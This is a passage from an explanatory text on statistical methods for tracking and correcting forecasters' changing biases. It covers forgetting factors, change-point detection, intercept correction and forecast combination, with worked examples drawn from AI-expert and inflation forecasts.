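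| Steps since last error | Variance, plain forgetting | Gain for next error | Estimated bias, with baseline | Variance, with baseline | Gain for next error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.57 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.38 | +0.43 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 0.65 | +0.23 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 17.3 | 0.95 | +0.03 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

An analyst who discounts every quarter reaches twenty steps in only five years. Under plain forgetting, the estimated bias would still be +0.6, and the next error would replace nearly all of it. Forgetting towards the baseline avoids both problems, but only if the baseline is sensible. If AI experts in general have been too cautious, their average bias is a better baseline than zero.

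*Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection* describes a learning model of this kind, in which a surprising observation moves the prior towards the baseline and an expected one moves it away. A simpler fix, called stabilized forgetting, limits the variance of the estimated bias without changing the estimate itself. At each step the analyst multiplies the variance P by a number μ just below 1 and adds a constant G, so the variance cannot rise above G/(1 − μ) when no new errors arrive.

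### Which forgetting schemes forecast best

Hill and Rodrigues compared a fixed forgetting factor with several more flexible schemes. One was stabilized forgetting, and another kept the uncertainty between a floor and a ceiling. Others lowered the factor after large forecast errors, on the theory that a large error means the model is out of date.

In their simulations, the coefficients of a forecasting model changed over 500 periods, much as a bias might. When the coefficients drifted at a steady rate, the mean squared forecast error was 0.022 with no forgetting, 0.008 with a fixed factor of 0.8, and between 0.008 and 0.009 with the flexible schemes. So forgetting helped a great deal, but the choice of scheme hardly mattered. The choice mattered more when coefficients jumped and one predictor became less informative halfway through. Forecast errors were similar, but stabilized and bounded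 forgetting tracked the coefficients with a mean squared error of 0.010, compared with 0.015 for the fixed factor.

Hill and Rodrigues then forecast US consumer price inflation and monthly returns on the S&P 500. The table compares each scheme's mean squared error with that of the best fixed factor, for test periods from about 2001 to 2019. The ranges cover different settings for how fast the weights on the underlying models could change.

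| Scheme | Inflation, one quarter ahead | Inflation, four quarters ahead | Shares, one month ahead | Shares, four months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilized | 11–12% lower | 4% lower to 1% higher | 1% lower to 1% higher | 3–5% lower |
| Bounded | 6–7% lower | 1–3% higher | 1–2% higher | 0–1% higher |
| Faster forgetting after large errors | 0–2% lower | 20–24% higher | 1–3% higher | 18–22% higher |

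Stabilized forgetting did best overall. It reduced squared error by up to 12%, which makes the typical error about 6% smaller. For forecasts of share returns one month ahead, the best fixed factor was 1 (no forgetting), and no scheme clearly improved on it. After December 2008, stabilized forgetting was slightly worse than the best fixed factor for forecasts four months ahead. Its settings also took some trial and error to find, so an analyst who must choose them in advance may gain less.

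Forgetting faster after large errors did badly at the longer horizons. Hill and Rodrigues suggest that these errors were mostly noise and that the scheme therefore discarded good data. Lowering the forgetting factors after poor results did help in Masuda and Irie's study, but their data included the surge in inflation after the pandemic, when conditions really had changed.

### Choosing the factor from the record

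The standard way to choose a factor is to test each candidate on the expert's own record. For each error, the analyst uses only the earlier errors to forecast a normal distribution with mean m and variance P + r. The score is the log of that distribution's density at the actual error. The factor with the highest total score would have predicted the record best.

Suppose six more of the expert's questions resolve, with errors of +0.2, +1.6, −0.3, +0.9, +1.4 and +0.4. The table gives scores for four forgetting factors on all twelve errors, assuming a noise variance of 1 and a starting estimate of zero, also with a variance of 1. The second column uses the total scores to give the probability of the record under each factor, relative to its probability with no forgetting.

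| Forgetting factor | Relative probability of the twelve errors | Estimated bias | Multiply next forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | +0.35 | 1.24 |
| 0.95 | 1.20 | +0.44 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 1.48 | +0.64 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | +0.71 | 1.53 |

The record is most probable under a forgetting factor of 0.8, but only 1.5 times as probable as under no forgetting and less than three times as probable as under a factor of 0.5. Yet the corrections from the four factors range from 24% to 53%. The analyst can average the four estimates, weighting each by how probable its factor makes the record, instead of using only the estimate from the best factor. If all four factors seemed equally likely beforehand, this average raises the next forecast by about 37%.

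A dozen errors barely distinguish the candidate forgetting factors because their estimates haven't had time to diverge. After one error, every factor gives the same estimate. Once the filters have settled down, if the bias drifts at the rate that 0.8 implies, it takes about 20 more errors on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 against 0.95. If 0.95 is the right factor, it takes about 90 to reach the same odds against 0.8. Both figures assume that the analyst already knows the size of the noise. A stable bias is therefore much harder to establish than a drifting one.

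Slow resolution makes this worse. If forecasts take two years to resolve, the analyst must test each factor on predictions that use only the errors known two years before the outcome. Raftery and colleagues faced a shorter delay in a steel mill, where the gauge measured the thickness of a metal strip only after another 24 samples had passed.

### Forgetting which forecaster was best

An analyst with several forecasters has to discount old evidence about each one's bias and old evidence about which of them is best. Dynamic model averaging, which Raftery and colleagues developed for the mill, uses a separate factor for each. The factor λ discounts the data behind each model's parameters, as δ does above, and α discounts the models' weights.

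Suppose Anna and Ben start with equal weights, and Anna's forecast gave the outcome four times the probability density that Ben's did. Bayes' theorem gives her a weight of 80% and him 20%. Before the next question, the analyst raises both weights to the power α and rescales them to sum to one. If α is 0.9, the weights become 78% and 22%, and if α is 0.5, they become 67% and 33%. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian model averaging, and as α approaches zero, the weights approach equality.

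The two factors can differ in principle. For example, a breakthrough might change every AI expert's bias without changing who is the best forecaster. In the mill, Raftery and colleagues found no gain from separate factors and set both to 0.99, though values from 0.97 to 0.995 gave similar results. During the unstable start of the run, averaging 17 models gave a mean squared error of 68.9, against 77.5 for the best of the three models engineers had previously used. Afterwards the errors were almost equal, at 20.6 and 20.7. But this record had 19,058 samples, which was long enough to use a factor with an effective memory of 100.

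Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection*, build a combined forecast with each of a dozen values of α, from 0.001 to 1, instead of committing to one. They then score these combinations as if they were forecasters and give more weight to those that did well recently. The effective factor can then fall when conditions change and rise again when they settle. The analyst still has to choose a factor for this second layer of scores, but the results depend on it less. The framework also accepts scores other than the logarithm of the probability density, such as the profit from a trading strategy.

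One simulation compared the methods on a quantity whose level jumped repeatedly between −1, 0 and 1, using 20 forecasters who each assumed a different fixed level. After tuning on the first 250 periods, dynamic model averaging had an average log score of −0.50 and the two-layer version −0.42, so the two-layer version gave a typical outcome about 8% more probability density. Ordinary Bayesian averaging scored −4.34 because it settled on one forecaster who was soon wrong. The simulation favours methods of this kind because there was always a forecaster whose assumed level was close to the truth.

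The results were different for the inflation data that McAlinn and West had used. Their method, which allows an intercept, had an average log score of 0.06, compared with −0.02 for the best single model. Bernaciak and Griffin report that neither dynamic model averaging nor their own method did very well on these data. At times all four models erred in the same direction, and weights that add up to one can't correct a shared bias.

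### A guarantee without a model of drift

All these methods assume something about how biases or weights change. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) instead proves a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes. It compares the analyst with someone who sees the whole record in hindsight, divides it into segments, and picks the best expert for each. Regret is the analyst's extra loss relative to this ideal.

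Their fixed-share method has two steps. After each outcome, the analyst multiplies every expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to the outcome, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Then each expert gives up a fraction s of their weight, which the others share equally. With N experts, if vᵢ is the weight of expert i after the first step, the new weight is

wᵢ = (1 − s)vᵢ + s(1 − vᵢ)/(N − 1)

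Suppose three experts have weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 after the first step. If s is 0.1, sharing changes the weights to 0.883, 0.0585 and 0.0585. Without sharing, an expert with a long run of poor forecasts could end up with a weight of one in a million, and would need an equally long run of good ones to recover. Sharing keeps each expert's weight high enough to recover quickly when their forecasts improve.

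To track a changing bias, the analyst can take one person's forecast and treat five corrected versions of it as the experts, shifted by −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1 on the logarithmic scale. When the bias changes, weight moves to another version.

If the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to each outcome, the regret over T outcomes, compared with the best division into m segments, is at most

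ln N + (m − 1) ln(N − 1) − (m − 1) ln s − (T − m) ln(1 − s)

*A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, 2014) gives this form. The analyst's extra loss comes from not knowing which expert is best in each segment or when the changes come. With a well-chosen s and a fixed number of changes, the total extra loss grows only with the logarithm of the length of the record, so the average per question shrinks towards zero.

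The guarantee is weak for a short record. With five experts, one change and 1,000 outcomes, the bound is 10.9 in total, or about 1% less probability for a typical outcome than the ideal gave it. With 12 outcomes the bound is 6.3, so the analyst's forecasts could give a typical outcome only 59% of the probability that the ideal gave it. These figures use the best value of s for each case, which the analyst wouldn't know in advance. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* shows how to tune s automatically, with some additional loss.

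The guarantee is also limited by the experts in the pool. If the true bias is +2 and the largest correction in the pool is +1, fixed-share will at best do about as well as a forecast that is still too low by a factor of 2.7. The bound also covers only the total loss over the whole record, so most of that loss can fall on the few questions right after a change.

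## Sudden shifts: when the bias jumps or changes sign

A forgetting factor works poorly when the bias jumps suddenly. Suppose an expert's bias jumps from −0.5 to +0.5 on the logarithmic scale. With a factor of 0.8, each new error closes a fifth of the remaining gap on average, so after three errors the estimated bias is about zero and the analyst makes almost no correction. After ten errors it is +0.39. A factor of 0.5 brings the estimate to +0.38 after only three errors, but the estimate stays noisy. If the noise in a single error has a standard deviation of 0.6, the estimate's standard error remains about 0.35 even if the bias never moves again. A plain average of the errors since the jump would have a standard error of 0.13 after twenty errors, and this would keep falling as more errors were added.

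To use that plain average, the analyst has to know when the jump happened and drop everything before it. Dropping it isn't always right, even when the date is certain.

### When errors from before a break still help

Suppose the analyst has n₁ errors from before the break and n₂ from after it, the noise has variance σ², and the bias shifted by d. The average of the new errors alone estimates the current bias with a mean squared error of

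σ²/n₂

The average of all the errors contains less noise, but the old errors pull it away from the current bias by n₁/(n₁ + n₂) of the shift. Its mean squared error is

(n₁/(n₁ + n₂))²d² + σ²/(n₁ + n₂)

Setting the second expression below the first and simplifying gives the condition for pooling:

d² < σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With twelve old errors, four new ones and σ = 1, pooling is better only if the shift is smaller than about 0.58. If σ is 0.6 on the logarithmic scale, the threshold is 0.35, or a factor of 1.4. The threshold is the square root of the right-hand side, which is also the standard error of the difference between the old and new averages. So pooling everything helps only when the shift is too small to detect reliably in the data.

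Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) prove a similar result for regression models in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Forecasters should use more data from before a break when the break is small, when they have few observations after it, and when the noise increased at the break.

The analyst can also give the old errors partial weight. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, show that after a single break the best weights form a step, with one weight for every old observation and a higher one for every new observation. Each old error should count as

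1/(1 + n₁d²/σ²)

of a new one. This fraction is the power a₀ that the power prior leaves the analyst to choose. The table applies it to twelve old errors and four new ones, with σ = 1.

| Shift d | Squared error, new only | Squared error, all pooled | Squared error, best weights | Twelve old errors count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 6.9 |
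| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| 1.67 | 0.25 | 1.63 | 0.23 | 0.3 |

In the last row, where the bias jumps from −0.5 to +0.5 with noise of 0.6, pooling performs very poorly and the best weights barely improve on dropping the old errors. All the old errors together are worth at most σ²/d² new ones, however many the analyst has.

If the bias has changed twice, the oldest errors may deserve the most weight. Pesaran and colleagues give an example in which a parameter was 0.5 noise standard deviations below its current value in the first period and 1.5 above it in the second. The best weights are highest for the first period, higher even than for the current one, because errors from the first period help cancel errors from the second. Few analysts will know both shifts well enough to use such weights.

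Usually the analyst doesn't know d or the date of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 observations with a break after the 75th. When a coefficient in the forecasting equation rose by half, estimating the date and dropping the earlier data cut the mean squared forecast error by 14% compared with using all the data. Averaging forecasts from windows of many different lengths, without estimating a date, cut it by 21%. When the coefficient doubled, estimating the date did better, cutting the error by 60%, compared with 44% for averaging. A large break is easier to date, though even then the estimates averaged the 62nd observation.

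Pesaran and colleagues also derive weights for an analyst who thinks the break was equally likely to have come at any date. These weights rise smoothly towards the present because they average over many possible breaks, each of which alone would produce a step. Their approximation for long records, applied to sixteen errors, gives the latest four 56% of the total weight. Discounting old errors gradually can therefore make sense even if the analyst believes the break was sudden.

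### Change-point detection

A Bayesian analyst can consider every possible date at once. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the run length, which here is the number of errors since the last break. The analyst keeps a probability for each run length, along with an estimate of the bias that uses only the errors in that run. Each new error requires four steps:

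1. Move a fraction h of the total probability to a fresh run, because a break may have just happened. This fraction is called the hazard rate.
2. Multiply the probability of each run by the density that its own estimate of the bias gave to the new error.
3. Rescale the probabilities to add up to one.
4. Update each run's estimate of the bias with the new error.

The estimated bias is the average over all runs, weighted by their probabilities. A new run starts from the analyst's original prior because Adams and MacKay assume that the parameters before and after a break are independent. The old record then doesn't affect the estimate of the new bias, which is sensible after large breaks but wastes data after small ones.

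The earlier example had six errors, three negative and then three positive. With a 10% hazard rate and the same prior as before, the most probable date for a break is between the third and fourth errors, but its probability is only 25%. The probability of no break is 41%. The estimated bias is +0.40, the same as the Kalman filter estimate for a drift variance of 0.1. With so few errors, the choice between assuming drift and assuming breaks hardly affects the estimate.

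Adams and MacKay tested the method on much longer records, including 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well. For that record, they assumed a break every 250 measurements on average. An analyst of AI forecasts has no comparable record from which to estimate the hazard rate and must choose it by judgment.

### Telling a jump from an accident

One large error may be an accident rather than a sign that the bias has changed. Harrison and Stevens describe a forecasting system that explicitly models changes in trend, changes in slope and one-off disturbances, and updates the probability of each with every new data point.

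An analyst tracking a forecaster's bias needs to consider only three possibilities for each error: an ordinary error, a jump in the bias, or an outlier. Before seeing the error, the analyst might give these probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, with jumps and outliers both typically about four times the size of the noise. Suppose the estimated bias is zero, with a variance of 0.1, and the next error is +4. The probability of an ordinary error falls to 4%, and the jump and the outlier get 48% each, because an error of +4 is equally likely under either. The following error usually shows which it was. If it is +3.5, the probability of a jump rises to about 97%, and if it is zero, the probability falls to about 3%.

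So the analyst needs one more resolved question before acting with any confidence. The wait is three months for quarterly inflation forecasts, but may be much longer for two-year forecasts about AI.

### When the analyst knows the date of the event

Sometimes the analyst knows of an event that could have changed the bias, such as the release of ChatGPT. The 1989 paper *Subjective intervention in formal models* argues that users must be able to intervene in forecasting models, because some events go beyond the model's existing form. In the drifting-bias model, the analyst can intervene by adding a large amount to the variance P once, at the date of the event. The gain jumps, so the next few errors move the estimate a long way, and then the gain falls back without further action. A forgetting factor can't do this, because its long-run gain stays the same.

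A robust prior is an alternative. The analyst sets the prior for the current bias to a mixture:

w × (estimate from the old record) + (1 − w) × (baseline prior)

The analyst then uses Bayes' theorem to update w after each new error. If the new errors resemble the old ones, the analyst keeps borrowing from the old record, and if they don't, w falls towards zero. An analyst who instead uses a power prior with the power fixed in advance discounts the old errors by the same amount whatever the new ones look like.

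The next example compares these methods when the bias changes sign. Twelve old errors average −0.8 noise standard deviations, and the next six average +0.87. The change-point column uses a hazard rate of 5% and assumes no break during the first twelve errors. For the intervention, the analyst adds 1 to the variance just before the first new error. The robust prior starts with w = 0.5 and a baseline with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimates start at −0.80 for the forgetting factor and −0.74 for the change-point and intervention methods.

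| New error | Forgetting factor 0.8 | Change-point detection | Intervention | Robust prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.1 | −0.42 | −0.47 | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| +0.3 | −0.28 | −0.37 | +0.24 | +0.22 |
| +1.4 | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.54 | +0.61 |
| +0.8 | +0.21 | +0.33 | +0.59 | +0.67 |
| +1.0 | +0.37 | +0.55 | +0.66 | +0.75 |
| +0.6 | +0.41 | +0.57 | +0.65 | +0.73 |

Change-point detection adapts more slowly at first than the forgetting factor. After two new errors it still puts the probability of no break at 81%, because the twelve old errors are strong evidence and its prior treats breaks as rare. That probability falls to 50% after the third new error and 14% after the sixth, by which time the method has adapted much further than the forgetting factor. If the noise is 0.6 on the logarithmic scale, the analyst would multiply the next forecast by 1.28 with the forgetting factor, 1.40 with change-point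 detection, 1.48 after the intervention and 1.55 with the robust prior.

The last two methods do better here mainly because the analyst gave them the right date. If nothing had changed at that date, the intervention would still have discarded most of the old record, and the standard error of the estimated bias after the first new error would be 0.72 instead of 0.27.

The robust prior has this kind of drawback too, but a smaller one. If four new errors had averaged −0.7, in line with the old record, w would have risen from 50% to 70%. The prior is also sensitive to the width of the baseline. After the first new error in the example, w is 28%. With a baseline standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, it would be 51%, because such a wide baseline gives little density to any particular error. An analyst who picks a very wide baseline to be open-minded will therefore borrow more from the old record.

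### Intercept correction

Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that structural change is the main source of forecast error, as Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2011) recount in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*. Clements and Hendry have studied a remedy called intercept correction, which needs no model of the change. The forecaster adds the latest error to the next forecast. If the last forecast was too low by 0.5, the next one goes up by 0.5.

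Adding the latest error to the next forecast removes a new bias after a single error, but it also adds that error's noise. With a bias b and noise variance σ², the mean squared error is b² + σ² without the correction and 2σ² with it, so the correction helps only if the bias is larger than σ. Adding the average of the last k errors instead gives σ²(1 + 1/k), which helps if the bias is larger than σ/√k. For b = 0.5 and σ = 0.6, the mean squared error is 0.61 without correction, 0.72 after adding the latest error and 0.45 after adding the average of the last four.

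Adding the latest error to the next forecast is equivalent to using a Kalman filter with a gain of 1. An outlier therefore damages both the forecast in which it occurs and the next one, which the analyst adjusts by the full error.

Long horizons make intercept correction riskier. When an expert forecasts two years ahead, the latest known error comes from a forecast made at least two years ago. If the bias was −0.5 then and is +0.5 now, the correction lowers a forecast that is already too low, and the average error doubles to +1.0.

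### Choosing the break date after seeing the errors

An analyst who searches a record for the most convincing break will often find one where there is none. Suppose coin tosses decide the signs of six errors. The chance that the first three share one sign and the last three share the other is 1 in 32, so a clean reversal at a date the analyst named in advance is fairly good evidence of a shift. But the chance of a clean reversal at some date is 10 in 64, or about one in six. An analyst who picks the date with the largest difference between old and new errors also tends to overestimate the shift, and so gives the old errors too little weight.

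Eklund and colleagues point out that standard tests for breaks have to assume that no break happened in the last 5 to 15% of the sample, so they can't detect the recent breaks that matter most to a forecaster. The tests also aren't designed for repeated use. Someone who tests again after every new observation will eventually find a false break, unless the threshold is strict enough to account for the repeated testing.

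Even a valid test finds a break only after some delay. For forecasters who detect one, Eklund and colleagues propose moving gradually from the model that uses all the data to a model that uses only data since the break. They also tried methods that need no break date, in simulations and on many British and American economic series. Averaging forecasts over different windows improved accuracy in many cases and reduced it only slightly when changes were small or rare. If breaks keep coming at random, exponential weights do better in their theory, because the squared error of a full-sample average grows in proportion to the length of the record, while that of an exponentially weighted average stays bounded.

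The date of a famous event, such as the release of ChatGPT, is a better break date than one picked from the errors. But an analyst who has seen the errors can still pick an event to fit them, because AI has had so many landmark releases that one will lie close to almost any apparent jump. The analyst should therefore choose a date, and estimate the probability of a break then, before calculating any errors. If the errors have already been calculated, averaging over several dates is safer than choosing one.

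### Forecast date, resolution date and horizon

Even with a fixed break date, it may be unclear which errors belong to the old record. Every error has a forecast date, a resolution date and a horizon, any two of which determine the third. A forecast made in 2021 that resolved in 2025 reflects what the expert believed before ChatGPT's release, but at least half of the period it covers came afterwards.

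Where the error belongs depends on what changed. If the expert changed, for example by learning from mistakes, the forecast date matters, so the 2021 forecast belongs to the old record. If the world changed, the error depends on how much of the horizon fell after the change. In the earlier example, an expert keeps assuming that some measure of AI capability doubles every year. Suppose the measure began doubling every six months at the start of 2023. All dates in the table refer to the start of the year.

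| Forecast made | Resolved | Horizon | Years after the change | Signed error | Error per year of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2022 | 4 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 2025 | 4 years | 2 | +1.39 | +0.35 |
| 2023 | 2025 | 2 years | 2 | +1.39 | +0.69 |
| 2025 | 2026 | 1 year | 1 | +0.69 | +0.69 |

An analyst who sorts errors by forecast date will find the 2021 forecast's large positive error in the old record and may conclude that the expert was already biased before the change. Sorting by resolution date puts that forecast in the new record, where its error per year is only half that of the others. Since the forecast doesn't fit either group, the analyst can leave such forecasts out or model the error as a function of the years that fell after the change.

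More data can't fully separate the effects of forecast date, resolution date and horizon, because the horizon is the resolution date minus the forecast date. Suppose an expert's error changes by a for each year later the forecast is made, by b for each year later the question resolves, and by c for each extra year of horizon. Raising a and c by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 leaves every predicted error unchanged. The analyst has to assume something about one of the three effects, such as that the forecast date has no effect of its own. A jump at a known date is easier to identify than a steady trend, but the analyst still needs forecasts with similar horizons from before and after the jump.

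Such forecasts are scarce, because recent errors come mostly from short horizons. As of October 2026, forecasts made since ChatGPT's release can only have resolved at horizons of less than four years, whereas older forecasts may have resolved at horizons of five or ten. Suppose an expert's bias has always been +0.2 per year of horizon. Old errors from five-year forecasts will then average +1.0, and new errors from one-year forecasts will average +0.2. The analyst will see a break that never happened, and may then raise the expert's next ten-year forecast by 0.2 when the correct adjustment is 2.0.

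Questions about when something will happen can mislead in the opposite direction. If an expert predicted in 2024 that an AI system would reach some milestone in 2030, the error can be known by 2026 only if the milestone came early. The known errors on such questions will therefore all be positive, even if the expert is unbiased. The analyst also has to count the predictions that are still open, because each one is evidence against a positive bias.

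## Long records from economics and weather forecasting

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected forecasts from American economists every quarter since late 1968, and weather services check their forecasts against measurements every day. Researchers can use records this long to see how forecasters' biases change and whether correcting for past errors would have helped.

### Inflation forecasts before and after 2021

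Croushore found that the survey's inflation forecasts were too low from 1971 to 1981 and slightly too high afterwards. Inflation first rose more than economists expected, then fell more than they expected after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply. The forecasts were too low again in 2021. That February, forecasters expected consumer prices to rise by about 2% over the year, but prices rose by almost 7%.

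Federal Reserve policymakers made the same mistake. Every December they publish projections of the next year's inflation in the *Summary of Economic Projections*. The table compares their median projection with the approximate outcome as first published, in per cent. The last column shows the error that would have remained if an analyst had added the previous year's error to each projection, a method called intercept correction.

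| Year | Projection | Outcome | Signed error | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.9 | 1.5 | −0.4 | |
| 2020 | 1.9 | 1.2 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| 2021 | 1.8 | 5.5 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
| 2022 | 2.6 | 5.5 | +2.9 | −0.8 |
| 2023 | 3.1 | 2.7 | −0.4 | −3.3 |
| 2024 | 2.4 | 2.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

The correction would have helped in 2020 and 2022 and hurt in the other three years. Over the five years, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) would have been 2.5 points with the correction and 2.1 without it. In 2023 the analyst would have added 2.9 points to a projection that was already too high. The comparison slightly favors the correction, because in December nobody knows the current year's inflation exactly. The projections also aren't pure forecasts, because each policymaker assumes the interest rates he or she thinks appropriate.

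Two large errors in a row might also be noise. Supply shortages after the pandemic and the rise in energy prices around Russia's invasion of Ukraine affected every forecaster. In August 2021 the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 4%, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and found that other central banks and outside forecasters had made similar errors. An analyst at the end of 2022 couldn't have known whether forecasters had acquired a lasting bias or had two years of shared bad luck.

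Errors in forecasts of economic growth also change over time. *Can we estimate macroforecasters' mis-behavior?* (Zanetti Chini, 2023) compares one-quarter-ahead forecasts of American output with the outcomes from 1969 to 2020 and finds gaps throughout the period. It tracks them with a version of the Kalman filter that gives improbable observations less weight. The filter multiplies each observation's influence by its probability density raised to the power 1 − q, where q is a parameter. If q is 1, this is the ordinary Kalman filter. If q is 0.9, an observation four standard deviations from its expected value has 45% of the influence of one that is exactly as expected.

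Zanetti Chini interprets q as a measure of how much forecasters rely on judgment and reports that q is correlated with the business cycle without matching it exactly. But a parameter that responds to outliers will also respond to unusual events in the economy, so its movements don't prove that the forecasters changed.

### Testing for a bias that comes and goes

To test forecasts for bias, economists usually fit a regression to the signed errors:

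error = a + c × forecast + noise

If the forecasts are unbiased, a and c are both zero. This test can miss a bias that changed sign during the record. Rossi and Sekhposyan therefore run the regression on every stretch of a fixed length. With ten-year stretches, for instance, they would test the first ten years, then the ten years starting one quarter later, and so on. They compare the largest test statistic with a threshold strict enough to allow for the number of stretches.

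If a record of 80 quarterly errors has a bias of +1 in the first half, a bias of −1 in the second half, and noise with a standard deviation of 2, its average error is about zero, so an ordinary test finds no bias. The average over the first 40 quarters is about +1, which is 3.2 standard errors from zero. A test on stretches half as long as the record has a 5% threshold of about 2.8 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, so it would typically detect the bias.

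If the analyst used stretches of eight quarters, an average of +1 would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero, and the threshold would rise to about 3.4. The analyst also needs wider standard errors when forecasts overlap than when they are independent. Two one-year forecasts made a quarter apart share nine months, so their errors are correlated.

A positive result means the forecasts were biased at some time, possibly long ago. In the example, an analyst who detected the bias at quarter 40 and raised every later forecast by 1 would have changed the bias from −1 to −2. The test is therefore more useful for explaining old errors than for correcting new forecasts.

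### How rational forecasters make long runs of errors

*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) offers an explanation for how careful professional forecasters can make persistent errors. They follow the data closely, but they don't know how the economy behaves over long periods and have few decades of data to learn from. The paper shows that Bayesian forecasters in this position can make errors that are biased and correlated over time. Its model reproduces the main patterns in professional forecasts of interest rates from 1980 to 2019 and in the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of economic growth from 1976 to 2019.

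For example, a forecaster might see inflation fall from 8% to 4% and think the fall is equally likely to be permanent or temporary. The forecaster also thinks a temporary fall has a 50% chance of ending in any given year, so he or she puts the chance of a return to 8% next year at 25% and forecasts inflation of 5%. If inflation stays at 4%, the forecaster becomes more confident that the fall is permanent and lowers the next forecast.

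| Year | Probability that the fall is temporary | Forecast | Error if inflation stays at 4% | Error if inflation returns to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0% | −1.0 | +3.0 |
| 2 | 33% | 4.7% | −0.7 | +3.3 |
| 3 | 20% | 4.4% | −0.4 | +3.6 |
| 4 | 11% | 4.2% | −0.2 | +3.8 |

If the fall is permanent, every error is negative, even though the forecaster uses Bayes' theorem correctly. The errors average zero only across both possibilities. In the first year, for example, the average is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0. Only one of the possibilities happens, so an economist looking back at the record will see four negative errors and may call them a bias.

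This would explain why Croushore, and later Eva and Winkler, found that old errors were so often useless for correcting economic forecasts. The forecaster in the example already learns from each error, so the errors shrink without outside correction. An analyst who also adds last year's error to the forecast assumes that the forecaster learns too slowly. That can be true of real forecasters, and Farmer and colleagues' model can't rule it out, because a forecaster who learns slowly by mistake can leave the same record as one who had good reason to be cautious.

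### Weighting forecasters by their recent errors

Analysts can also use old errors to decide whom to trust. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, proposed giving more weight to forecasters with smaller squared errors, and considered giving recent errors more influence. For two forecasters whose errors are uncorrelated, the first one's weight is

w₁ = S₂/(S₁ + S₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of their recent squared errors. If Anna's sum is 4 and Ben's is 12, she gets 75% of the weight and he gets 25%.

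Weighting schemes have often failed to beat a simple average of forecasts. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested many schemes on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. These included weights based on past performance, trimmed averages and estimates of the best possible weights. Only a few beat the simple average for economic growth and unemployment. The evidence for inflation was better, but it weakened after Genre and colleagues allowed for the number of schemes they had tried. If an analyst tries 20 useless schemes and each has an independent 5% chance of looking significantly better than the average, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Genre and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume the improvements would last.

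The main reason is that the weights are hard to estimate and the possible gain from them is small. For example, 20 forecasters might share an error with a variance of 1, caused by events that none foresaw. Each might also have an individual error, with a variance of 0.5 for the better ten and 1.5 for the others. The next table shows the expected squared error of the combined forecast when the weights add to one.

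| Weights | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1.05 |
| Best possible, if the analyst knows them exactly | 1.04 |
| Best possible, estimated by regression from 40 quarters | 2.02 |
| Best possible, estimated by regression from 400 quarters | 1.09 |

Half the forecasters have three times the individual error variance of the others, yet perfect knowledge of this would reduce the combined squared error by only 1.2%. Estimating the 19 free weights from ten years of data nearly doubles it. With a normal distribution of errors, the expected squared error under estimated weights is the best possible one multiplied by

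1 + k/(n − k − 1)

where k is the number of free weights and n the number of past outcomes. The estimated weights would match equal ones only after about 1,600 quarters, or 400 years. Even that assumes that nobody's skill changes in the meantime.

Elliott shows that the possible gain is small because forecasters share a large error. Even when the best weights are far from equal, using them reduces the total error only slightly.

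An analyst can reduce the damage from estimation error by constraining the weights. Weights inversely proportional to each forecaster's squared errors are fairly safe because they require estimating only 20 variances and no correlations. But in the example they would gain less than 1%, with a squared error of about 1.04, even if the analyst knew the variances exactly. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, estimated the best weights for the European survey but required them to be positive and to sum to one, which limits how extreme they can become. They report good results on new data, even with many forecasters.

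Recent performance may be more informative for statistical models than for professional forecasters. In *Forecast Combination for Euro Area Inflation*, Hubrich and Skudelny found that the relative performance of short-term inflation models varied considerably over time, and that weighting the models by performance did better than simply averaging them. Professional forecasters, unlike models, can copy whoever did well, which makes past differences between them less useful.

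Correcting a shared bias can help more than reweighting if the bias is large and lasts. McAlinn and colleagues used a drifting intercept to cut the squared error of two-year inflation forecasts to about a third of the best single model's. The forecasters were again models, however, and for wages the method did slightly worse than the best single model.

### Panels whose members come and go

The regression in the last example needs 20 people who all answered the same 40 surveys, but real panels are much less complete. From late 1968 to early 2021, almost 450 people contributed to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, but each gave only 19 forecasts on average, less than five years' worth. In the four surveys of 2020, 49 people supplied 151 forecasts out of a possible 196.

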